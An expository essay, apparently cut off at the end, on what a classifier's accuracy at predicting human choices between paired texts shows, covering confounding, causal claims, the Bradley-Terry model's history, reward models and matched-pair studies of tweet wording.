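# What a classifier's accuracy at predicting human choices between two texts shows about the texts

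## What is being inferred from the accuracy

Preference data record which of two texts people chose, such as two headlines for one article or two answers to one question. A researcher can train a classifier on some of the pairs and measure how often it predicts the chosen text in the remaining pairs. This accuracy is often well above 50%. People in marketing, computational linguistics and AI development report such figures and draw conclusions from them that range from "these votes are not random" to "this is what readers want". Judging how far the accuracy supports each conclusion requires statistics and, for the stronger ones, causal inference.

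In an invented example, someone on a gardening forum asks why a tomato plant's leaves have turned yellow, and two members reply. Answer A reads: "Probably too much water. Push a finger 2 inches into the soil, and if it feels wet, leave the plant alone for 3 days." Answer B reads: "Could be lots of things. Yellow leaves are very common on tomatoes and mostly nothing to worry about." Answer A gets 41 upvotes and answer B gets 12. An analyst collects 20,000 pairs like this one, trains a classifier on 18,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. The classifier picks the answer with more upvotes in 1,400 of the test pairs, or 70%.

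An accuracy of 72 to 73% is realistic. A language model fine-tuned on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which holds 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, reached that accuracy on the test set, according to the dataset's documentation.

The analyst keeps the 2,000 *held-out pairs* out of training and uses them only to measure accuracy, because a large model can memorise its training pairs and score close to 100% on them even if the votes were random. *Pair accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the text people chose. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses this measure for predictions of which headline readers will click, and counts a tie as an error. The *chance level* is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when the order of the two texts is random. The analyst has to shuffle the order because,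 if the file always listed the winner first, a program that always answered "first" would be right every time.

Upvotes are one kind of *engagement data*, meaning records of what people did with a text, such as clicks, shares and time spent. People's choices between AI responses are similar data, and a *reward model* learns from them to give each response a score. Developers use the score to select among responses or to train the system that writes them. Pair accuracy is a common measure of a reward model's quality too, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) defines it as the share of test cases in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The formula that usually links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents it, the chance that one response beats the other depends only on the difference between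 their scores.

### Five claims

Someone who reports the 70% may have any of these in mind:

1. The labels are not independent of the texts. (A label is the record of which text won.)
2. Wording makes the difference, and not topic, author, timing or exposure.
3. Particular features, ones that a person could name, carry the accuracy.
4. Changing those features changes what people choose.
5. Those features are the intended ones: the properties that the people who collected the data meant the choices to reflect.

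Held-out accuracy bears directly only on claim 1. The other claims in the list need other evidence, and how much of it an analyst should look for depends on what the accuracy is used for.

Sometimes a classifier's accuracy is used only to show that the labels depend on the texts. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers rank AI-generated graphic designs. They argue that every new preference dataset should pass a check for learnable signal before anyone trains on it. Their own check compares the designers' rankings with one another, but a classifier that beats chance on held-out pairs gives much the same assurance.

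An editor who wants to learn what readers respond to needs much more than accurate predictions, because advice about wording is useful only if following it changes what readers do. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, point out that wording is one of the few things an author controls, and it is much easier to change than the number of followers they have.

Using a classifier as a reward model depends on every inference in the list. A system trained to score highly will produce more of whatever raises the score, including features that merely happened to accompany good answers in the data. The 70% accuracy is enough for a developer who only wants to forecast votes on the gardening forum.

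### Labels, circumstances and wording

The argument for claim 1 starts by supposing that the votes on the forum had nothing to do with the texts. If we then sorted the pairs into two piles by whether the first or second answer won, both piles would be samples from the same distribution, because the order of the answers is random. No classifier could put new pairs in the right pile more than half the time except by luck. A score of 1,400 out of 2,000 is far too high to be luck, so the votes did have something to do with the texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, develop this reasoning into a general procedure for deciding whether two samples come from one distribution. Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, observe that anyone who checks a classifier against random guessing is running such a test,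 intentionally or not.

Accuracy above 50% is evidence that the votes follow a pattern the classifier can detect in the texts. An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the votes are random or that this particular classifier missed the pattern.

The accuracy also leaves open why the labels go with the texts. Answer A might have come from a well-known member whose posts the others upvote because she wrote them. She often gives measurements and tells people to push a finger into the soil. The classifier could reach 70% accuracy by learning to recognize her habits and those of a few dozen other popular members. Claim 1 would then be true, because the labels do depend statistically on the texts. But claim 2 would be false, because the same answer under a newcomer's name would have earned about as many votes as answer B.

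*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports an extreme case of this in a related problem, detecting machine-written Russian text. A model using 22 features of style separated human from machine texts almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.9973. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks one class above the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But a model given only the name of each text's source scored 1.0000, because the human texts came from online platforms, the machine texts came from generation channels, and no source supplied both. A detector could therefore score very well on this corpus by learning traces of how it was assembled. For example, sentences repeated word for word appeared only in the human texts, mostly as artefacts of the collection process, and they pushed the classifier towards "human".

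Claim 2 requires control over circumstances, either in how the analyst picks the pairs or in who sees which text. The Stanford dataset has a partial control of the first kind. Early comments on Reddit get more votes because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is not the earlier one. This controls for the advantage of commenting early, but not for the author's popularity. It also means that the winner is nearly always the later comment, so a phrase that marks a comment as late, such as "as others have said", could predict winning for that reason alone.

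Tan and colleagues hold more fixed by comparing two tweets by the same author that link to the same web page. They find that predicting which of the two is more popular is much harder than predicting popularity when author and topic can vary. Their classifier still got 65.6% of new pairs right, which is decent evidence that wording has some effect on popularity.

Randomly assigning texts to readers provides still stronger evidence. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) note that people choose what they read. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them well, so the ratings reflect the audience as well as the text. Random assignment removes this source of bias.

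### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Suppose the forum strips the names, shows each visitor one of the two answers at random, and counts upvotes per view, and the analyst's retrained classifier still gets 70%. The difference must now lie in the texts, but the accuracy doesn't show which features are responsible. Answer A names a cause, gives an instruction and contains two numerals. It is also six words longer than answer B and hedges less. A neural network combines all of this into a single score without showing what each feature contributed, and the score may be a sum of thousands of faint cues that have no names. In that case, wording matters but claim 3 is still false.

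The share of a classifier's accuracy that named features can explain varies between datasets. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note that reward models predict choices accurately but "do not yield insight as to why". They used an algorithm to extract a small set of recurring differences between paired AI responses, had a language model describe each one in plain words ("uses emojis", "refuses user's request"), and then predicted people's choices from those differences alone. On average, this recovered 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. The remaining third came from signal that the extracted features did not capture. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) found that in a popular hate-speech dataset, just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information about the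 label that the language model BERT could use. Evidence for claim 3 comes from isolating or removing a feature and measuring how the prediction changes.

Suppose the analyst replaces the network with a one-line rule, "pick the answer with more numerals", and the rule predicts 68% of the choices correctly. The rule uses one identifiable feature and is nearly as accurate as the network. This result alone doesn't justify advising the forum's members to put numbers in their answers.

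The advice could be useless if people who know about tomatoes tend to write down measurements and voters reward the knowledge. Editing answer B to begin "Could be any of 5 things" might then not change its votes. If it didn't, Claim 4 would be false, even though the forum assigned its visitors at random. Random assignment shows that answer A as a whole draws more votes than answer B, but answer A contains both numerals and the correct diagnosis, so it can't show which of them draws the votes. Lin and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, writing that random assignment removes "all confounding outside of the text".

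*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010), a standard reference in statistics, draws the general distinction between explanatory and predictive modelling. Explanatory modelling tests hypotheses about causes, while predictive modelling applies a model to data to forecast new observations, which requires only an association. Shmueli shows that even when the analyst knows the correct causal model, a simpler, wrong model can forecast better because it has less to estimate and so makes smaller estimation errors. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has found the causes. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their own features, adding that a model can learn a feature that isn't causal. Jung and An find that headlines with a question mark lose more often than rival headlines for the same article, and that a model fine-tuned on the clicks reproduces the pattern. They describe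 such results as showing "what each predictor weighs, not why readers clicked".

Prediction can still help someone who wants an explanation. Shmueli lists several uses for it, including suggesting new hypotheses and measuring how predictable a phenomenon is. If a theory of forum voting predicts with 55% accuracy and a black-box model reaches 70%, the theory has evidently left something out. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reports a related argument, that a model which predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented something real. But the paper's full title limits the safe use to "causally consistent" models, and a text classifier that is free to exploit any correlation it finds cannot be assumed to be one.

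Testing claim 4 requires an intervention in which researchers rewrite a text to change one feature, keep the rest the same as far as possible, and see whether people choose differently. Such an experiment can also show that a feature affects readers' choices even though the classifier never used it. Claim 3 is about the classifier and claim 4 is about people, so evidence for one is a poor substitute for evidence for the other.

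### Intended and unintended features

Finally, suppose that numerals do win votes. Somebody rewrites answer B to say that "4 in 10" tomato plants get yellow leaves, and its count doubles. The figure might be made up, and it doesn't help the person with the sick plant. If the analyst collected the votes to measure helpfulness, claim 4 is true but claim 5 is false.

What counts as "intended" depends on the purpose, so this inference can't be tested with data on the votes alone. The analyst has to say what the choices were supposed to reflect and then measure it separately, for example by asking experts to rate the answers or by finding out whether the plant recovered. According to the Stanford documentation, the labels are meant to reflect helpfulness, but the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and comments that already have many votes tend to attract more because scores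 are public.

With AI responses, the mismatch can be large. Movva and colleagues examined votes from LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of two AI models, and the strongest preference they found was against refusals. After adjustment for length, a response that refused the request won about 31 percentage points less often, and the response that beat it was often toxic. A developer who wanted to capture general quality would also be training on these preferences.

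In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked 1,396 people how much they cared about seven attributes of AI responses, including factuality and safety, and then had them rate responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures meant to represent the seven attributes. Flaws in those measures may partly explain this result. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who prioritised an attribute did favour the models that others saw as strong on it. These findings are associations, so they also leave claim 4 open.

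Engagement data allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask people whether they wanted what they engaged with. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users. They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for predicted engagement with the most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. That result might still be acceptable to a platform that sells advertising, since its aim was to predict engagement.

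## The Bradley-Terry model, from psychology and sport to texts

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual link between a classifier's scores and people's choices, comes from chess tournaments and psychology experiments. A chess player's rating can be based on that player's own results because they play many games, but a text may appear in only one comparison, so its score has to draw on comparisons of other texts.

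### Chess players and handwriting samples

If everyone in a chess tournament plays everyone else equally often, counting wins gives a fair ranking. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank players in tournaments that broke off early, when some had played more games than others. His 1929 paper, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* in the English translation of 2001, begins by noting that counting wins "fails completely" in that case. Zermelo gave each player a positive number, the player's strength, and assumed that

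P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B.

If three players, A, B and C, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C, and 4 to 1 for A over C. Because the odds multiply along the chain, the games between A and B and between B and C are enough to predict how A would do against C, even in an unfinished tournament where those two never meet.

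Zermelo tried the method on the New York chess tournament of 1924. Glickman reports in *Introductory note to 1928* that the winner, Emanuel Lasker, who was also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation. Hardly anyone else noticed the work, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently came up with the same model, which is now named after them. According to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians did not generally learn of Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s.

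Bradley and Terry advised people to compare the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes. The logarithm of a strength is what most people now mean by a Bradley-Terry score. With scores the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. The three players have scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. A difference of 0.69 gives 2/3 and a difference of 1.39 gives 4/5, as before.

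The psychologist Louis Thurstone reached nearly the same model from a different question. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he tried to explain why a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days doesn't always prefer the same one. He proposed that the excellence a person sees in a sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever sample looks better at that moment. In the simplest version of his theory, the fluctuations follow a normal curve with the same spread for every sample. How often one sample wins then shows how far apart the two typical values are.

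Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model differ only in the shape of the curve, and only slightly. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 80.6% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 80%. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount that someone at a sports statistics conference asked Hamilton, then a student, why she should choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone, and he had no good answer. They collect about two dozen derivations to give a better one, but acknowledge that the two models usually give very similar fits.

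The variation in Thurstone's account could be within one person or between people. He started with one person who judges repeatedly, then extended the theory to a group whose members judge once each. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula for AI responses from a group in which each annotator has fixed opinions, and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to judge the pair. So a 2/3 probability of choosing answer A could mean that every reader wavers between the two answers, or that two thirds of the readers always prefer A. Both produce the same data when each reader votes once. An editor would want to know which is true, because in the second case a third of the readers might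 be better served by a different answer.

R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from an assumption about choosing among several options. His choice axiom states that removing some options doesn't change the ratio between the others' chances of being chosen. If people choose among A, B and C with strengths 4, 2 and 1, they pick A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Without B, A's chance rises to 4/5 and C's to 1/5, so A is still four times as likely to be chosen as C. The axiom holds for every set of options only if each option has a fixed strength and people choose in proportion to it, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model.

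The axiom can fail when options resemble each other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions the best-known case, the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter drives half the time and takes the blue bus half the time. If the city adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, but the two buses would probably share the existing bus trips. Similarly, if three of four answers to a forum question about a tomato plant give the same advice, they may split the votes, and each will look weaker than it would in a direct contest with the fourth.

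### Fitting strengths to results

In practice nobody knows the strengths, and the analyst has to work back to them from the results. Suppose that each pair of players plays 15 games. A beats B in 10 of them, B beats C in 10, and A beats C in 12. For any proposed strengths, the analyst can calculate how probable these results were by multiplying together the model's probabilities for all 45 games. This product is the likelihood. It is easier to work with its logarithm, which is a sum over the pairs:

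log-likelihood = sum of [A's wins over B × log P(A beats B) + B's wins over A × log P(B beats A)]

The best-fitting strengths maximize the log-likelihood. If all three players were equally strong, it would be −31.2. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 raise it to −26.6, which makes the results nearly 100 times as probable, and no other ratio of strengths gives a higher value.

At the best fit, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number, which is 22 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. Hamilton and colleagues show that, for a fixed schedule, the ratings depend only on these totals and not on who beat whom. This is efficient if the model is right, but it discards useful information if the model is wrong.

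A unique best fit doesn't always exist. If C had lost every game, lowering C's strength would always raise the likelihood, so the best estimate would be zero. If A and B had played only each other, and C and D had played only each other, the results wouldn't show whether A was better than C. In 1957, Lester Ford gave the condition that rules out both problems. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, by Butler and Whelan, discusses how some of the estimated probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1 when the condition fails.

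Even when Ford's condition holds, the fit determines only the ratios between strengths. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1. On the logarithmic scale, the analyst can add any constant to all the scores without changing the predictions, so a score of 3 isn't good or bad by itself. The answers in a thread might all be terrible and still have high scores. If every comparison is between two answers to the same question, the constant can differ from question to question. The analyst then can't tell directly from the votes whether the best answer about tomatoes is better than the best answer about roses.

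### Elo ratings and tennis

Refitting the whole model after every game is laborious, especially by hand. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the ratings committee of the United States Chess Federation, devised a system that updates ratings as results come in. The federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970, according to Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present*. The update, as *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) gives it, is

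new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the largest possible change. If K is 30 and A has a 2/3 chance against B, A gains 10 points by winning and loses 20 by losing. A surprising result changes the rating more than an expected one.

This is an online version of the Bradley-Terry fit: it processes the games one at a time. When the prediction comes from the logistic formula, the result minus the prediction is the slope of that game's log-likelihood with respect to the player's score. Each update therefore moves the score a small step in the direction that increases that log-likelihood. Chess ratings use a different unit, in which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so A's 2 to 1 advantage over B is about 120 points.

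Sports are a useful test of how accurate such ratings can be, because each competitor has a long record and outcomes are public. Kovalchik (2016), in *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, compared 11 published forecasting models on 2,395 men's professional matches from the 2014 season. The forecasts used only earlier results. The Elo ratings came from the news site FiveThirtyEight, whose version uses a K of about 131 for a player's first match and about 39 after 100 matches, so newcomers' ratings settle quickly.

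| Method | Matches predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 1 year of results | 62% |
| Bradley-Terry, 2 years of results | 65% |
| Elo, about 1 year of results | 67% |
| Always picking the higher-ranked player | 68% |
| Elo, whole career | 70% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 72% |

The best rating system predicted the winner in 70% of matches, only 2 percentage points more than picking the higher-ranked player did. Comparing it with a coin toss (50%) therefore makes it look more impressive than it is. It was right more often in matches involving a top-30 player (75%) than in the rest (64%).

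The Bradley-Terry entry's poor result is a little misleading, because Elo's formula for the probability of winning is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units. The entries used different data. The Bradley-Terry version counted the games that players won within matches and treated each court surface separately, while the Elo version counted whole matches. Kovalchik suspects that games are a less reliable guide to who wins a match. The Bradley-Terry version also underrated the favourites, predicting only 80 wins for every 100 that the higher-ranked players had.

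Some of the errors would remain even with perfect ratings, because the better player sometimes loses. In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, someone who knew the strengths exactly and always picked the stronger player would be right in 71% of games.

A rating predicts who will win but doesn't show why. Elo wanted a system to estimate the relative strengths of competitors "however strength may be defined". Two tennis players may have the same high rating, one because of a strong serve and the other because of good fitness or a knack for winning close matches. A rating can also reflect circumstances. Kovalchik notes that tournaments are designed to help the highest-ranked players advance, which makes ranking a better predictor of winning than it would otherwise be.

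Thurstone wrote that "the first requirement" was to specify what the judges were comparing, whether weight, greyness or excellence of handwriting. Most people who now use his idea are less strict. Researchers who have teachers compare school essays in pairs do specify it, but nobody tells visitors to a gardening forum what quality they should upvote. Thurstone also pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that even with clear instructions, there is no objective standard for whether such judgments are correct. The proportions only measure how often people judged the same way.

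### From players to texts

AI developers use the Bradley-Terry model in two easily confused ways. In one, the competitors are the chatbots themselves, as on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and each chatbot gets its own fitted strength, as a chess player does. Sun and colleagues cite 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 matches per chatbot.

A reward model has to score individual responses, and most responses appear in only one comparison, so a typical dataset with N responses contains N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating N separate strengths from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

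The classical method fails on the gardening forum's data. If no answer appears twice, the 20,000 pairs contain 40,000 answers, each of which has either won or lost its only contest, so the data violate Ford's condition completely. The likelihood keeps rising as the winners' strengths grow towards infinity and the losers' shrink towards zero. The model would fit the past votes perfectly but give no prediction for a new answer.

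Statisticians had already met this problem in sport, where a forecaster may need to rate a team that hasn't played yet. The forecaster can calculate the team's score from known features, such as its players or budget. In 1973 A. Springall proposed a version of the model in which the score is a weighted sum of such features, also called covariates. For texts, the features could be the number of words, the number of numerals or the presence of a question mark.

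Of the two answers about yellow leaves, answer A contains two numerals and one hedge ("probably"), and answer B contains no numerals and two hedges ("could be" and "mostly"). Suppose the fitted weights are 0.3 for each numeral and −0.4 for each hedge. Answer A then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and answer B scores −0.8. The logistic function converts the difference of 1.0 into a 73% chance that answer A wins.

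The analyst can get the same number by subtracting the features first. Answer A has two more numerals and one fewer hedge, so the difference in score is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.0. In general,

P(A beats B) = logistic(weights × (features of A − features of B))

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs and the winner as the outcome. Any statistics package can fit it.

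Logistic regression normally includes a constant term, which here would represent an advantage for whichever text comes first. Glickman explains that chess statisticians include one for the player with the white pieces. When the analyst has shuffled the order of the texts, there is no such advantage to estimate, so the analyst can leave out the constant.

Any feature the two texts share also cancels out in the subtraction. If both answers are about tomatoes, the model can't use the fact that tomato threads attract more votes than rose threads. This helps anyone studying wording. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage for training a reward model, since a model based on features can learn from any pair. But with pairs from different threads, the topic no longer cancels out, and the classifier can use it to predict the winner.

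The weights also replace the connections that Ford's condition requires. Two answers can have comparable scores even if no comparison links them, directly or through other answers, because they share features with answers that people did compare. But the training pairs must differ in the relevant features. If both answers in every pair had the same number of numerals, the weight on numerals could be anything, and predictions for pairs that differ in numerals would be arbitrary.

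Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this idea into a general measure of connectivity between training pairs and test pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82%. The model trained on the Stanford dataset of Reddit comments, which had the highest connectivity to the test pairs, came second at 78%. Two datasets focused on safety had much lower connectivity, and their models reached 74 to 75%, even though they separated winners from losers by larger differences in score. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that accuracy on one kind of pair may not carry over to another.

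Today a neural network usually replaces the weighted sum. It computes a score from the whole text, and the logistic function of the score difference still gives the probability. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities from such a network approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. One assumption is that each text has a true score that depends smoothly on its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text.

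That assumption takes the place of a chess player's long record of results. A player with a bizarre style still gets an accurate rating, because the rating comes from the player's own games. The model predicts a text's score from its features. A forum answer with a brilliant and unusual joke therefore gets roughly the score of the answers it resembles, which may be badly wrong for that answer.

High pair accuracy is weak evidence that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, because accuracy depends only on which text has the higher score, not on the size of the difference. Squaring all the strengths would leave the accuracy unchanged while making every predicted probability more extreme. Sun and colleagues argue that reward models don't need the Bradley-Terry formula, since picking the better response requires only the right order. They propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative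 and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs.

### Choices that no score can represent

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, whatever the scores. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting. With 100 texts there are 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has to produce all of these probabilities from only 99 independent score differences.

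Cycles can arise among texts even if each reader is consistent. For example, three equally large groups of readers might rank three answers to the tomato question, one quick (A), one thorough (B) and one friendly (C). The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

If people compare each pair equally often, the three answers win equally often, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Ranking the answers can match at most two of the three majorities, for an accuracy of 56%. Someone who remembered which answer wins each pair would be right 67% of the time. So a scoring model can have low accuracy even when the choices are not close to random. A classifier that reads both texts together, without reducing each one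 to a single score, may do better.

Choices can also violate the model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 67% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 80% of the time. If the true figure is only 70%, and each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts about 63% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C. All three probabilities are wrong, but the model still picks the more popular answer in every pair, so its accuracy is unaffected.

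Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, the compromise is the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight. If people had hardly ever compared A with C in the last example, the fit would have stayed near 67%, 67% and 80%. So when the model is wrong, the scores depend partly on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

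They checked this in a simulation with artificial choices. They made the choices follow the model in one version, and in the other they altered the probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the first version and 6.6 in the second. More data brought the scores close to the best available ones in both versions, but in the second it couldn't remove the error from using the wrong model.

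### Scores that depend on how the pairs were drawn

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a situation in which the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit, even though no reader has compared the two answers in any pair. An analyst starts with a pile of popular answers and a pile of unpopular ones, draws one at random from each, and labels the popular one the winner.

For two answers y and z, the chance of drawing y as the winner and z as the loser is y's frequency in the popular pile times z's frequency in the unpopular pile. The chance of the reverse is z's frequency in the popular pile times y's in the unpopular one. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that y is the winner, and these equal the ratio of two strengths, where

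strength of an answer = its frequency among winners / its frequency among losers

The score is the logarithm of this ratio, which statisticians call a log density ratio. It measures how typical a text is of the winners' pile compared with the losers' pile.

Suppose we compare answers only by whether they include a measurement. If 60% of the popular answers include one and 30% of the unpopular answers do, answers with a measurement have a strength of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the others have a strength of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. An answer with a measurement then beats one without it 78% of the time. If the analyst keeps the same popular answers but takes the unpopular ones from a different forum, where only 10% include a measurement, the 78% becomes 93%. The accuracy of the rule "pick the answer with a measurement, and guess if both or neither have one" also rises from 65% to 75%, although readers' preferences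 and the popular answers have not changed.

Readers who see a high pair accuracy should therefore ask where the losing texts came from, because a classifier that separates good answers from spam may have learned mostly to recognize spam.

The Bradley-Terry model fits when winners and losers are drawn independently, but real comparisons between two texts may follow it even when they aren't. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever comparisons follow the model, some process of independent drawing would produce the same preference probabilities. They suggest that the model may be wrong for pairs in which someone made the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two texts depend heavily on each other. Edited pairs are also among the most useful for isolating the effect of wording, because almost everything else about the two texts is the same.

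## Building pairs in which the wording is what differs

An analyst with 20,000 pairs of gardening answers can't attribute the difference in votes to wording without ruling out other explanations. The winning answer might have had a more popular topic, a better-known author, more time on the page or a lucky first vote. Researchers who study engagement data can seldom test different wordings under the same circumstances, so they search the records for pairs in which these circumstances happened to be equal. Each restriction on the pairs rules out an explanation, but most restrictions also reduce the amount of data.

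### One author and one link

The first things to match within a pair are topic and author, because both strongly affect popularity and leave traces in the text. Both match when the same person writes twice about the same thing. Tan and colleagues noticed that Twitter users do this surprisingly often, posting the same link again with different words. The ABC account, for example, shared one article as "Workers, families take stand against Thanksgiving hours", which got 46 retweets. Another version, which named two of the employers, Staples and Medieval Times, got 27. A crawl of 236,000 accounts found 1.77 million such pairs.

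The timing still differed within each pair. The first tweet might do better because it was new, or the second because the first already looked stale. To see how much this mattered, Tan and colleagues used another 632,000 pairs in which an author had tweeted the same text twice. (Twitter blocked exact repeats, but some users avoided the block by adding a space.) Since the wording was the same, any consistent gap in retweets had to come from timing or audience. When the second copy followed within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, the two copies got about the same number of retweets on average, and the correlation between their counts was 0.85. In the other pairs the correlation was 0.31, and the first copy tended to get more retweets. The researchers therefore kept only reworded pairs that met the same two conditions.

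They then discarded the half of the pairs with the most similar texts, which removed minor changes such as typo corrections. They sorted the rest by how many more retweets the second tweet got than the first, and kept the top and bottom 5%. This left 11,404 pairs, about 1 in 155 of the original collection. Because equal numbers came from each end, a program that always chose the second tweet would be right only half the time.

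Their classifier was a logistic regression on the differences between the two texts in word counts and 39 hand-made features, such as length and resemblance to a headline. It reached 66.5% in cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each part of the data after training it on the rest. The 65.6% mentioned earlier is its accuracy on 1,770 new pairs by authors who didn't appear in the first set. The researchers ran that test only once, so they couldn't have tuned the classifier to it.

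People could do the task too, though not easily. Tan and colleagues showed 100 of the pairs to 106 crowd workers and asked which tweet others would be more likely to retweet. The average worker was right 61.3% of the time, and eight did worse than chance. The majority answer among the 39 judgments on each pair was right 73% of the time, because many of the individual mistakes cancelled out. When at least 80% of the judgments on a pair agreed, the majority was right more than 90% of the time, but less than a third of the pairs had that much agreement. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, which did not control for topic and author, two people scored between 74% and 81%.

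### A classifier that learned the circumstances

Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on unmatched tweets, the 10,000 most retweeted and the 10,000 least retweeted from a separate collection. They gave it each tweet's words, the author's follower count, and the day and hour of posting. It told the two groups apart 98.8% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the same classifier scored 55.9% in one test and 55.3% in the other.

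Almost none of what the classifier learned in reaching 98.8% accuracy carried over to pairs that differ mainly in wording. Much of it should have if the accuracy had come from knowing which wording attracts retweets. Dependence on follower counts, which are no help when both tweets have the same author, doesn't explain the failure. When Tan and colleagues removed the follower count and retrained the classifier, its score on controlled pairs didn't improve. The words themselves must have carried information about topic and author. Those that counted most in a tweet's favour included "bieber", "fans", "teen" and "sale", which indicate who is tweeting and about what. For the classifier trained on controlled pairs, they included "retweet", "breaking" and "official".

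Part of the drop is probably because the controlled pairs were harder. A controlled pair might differ by only 10 or 15 retweets, while the most and least retweeted tweets on a platform differ by far more. But a classifier trained only on the words in controlled pairs, with about half as many examples and no metadata, did clearly better on those pairs than the classifier trained on uncontrolled tweets. So wording had a learnable effect in the controlled pairs, and the uncontrolled classifier had mostly missed it despite its 98.8% accuracy. Anyone who reports high accuracy on unmatched texts as a wording effect has to explain why that accuracy would hold up on controlled pairs.

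### When the later text wins

On most forums, people seldom answer the same question twice, so pairing answers within a thread matches the topic but usually not the author. The Stanford dataset handles authorship only by excluding comments from moderators, deleted accounts and the person who asked the question.

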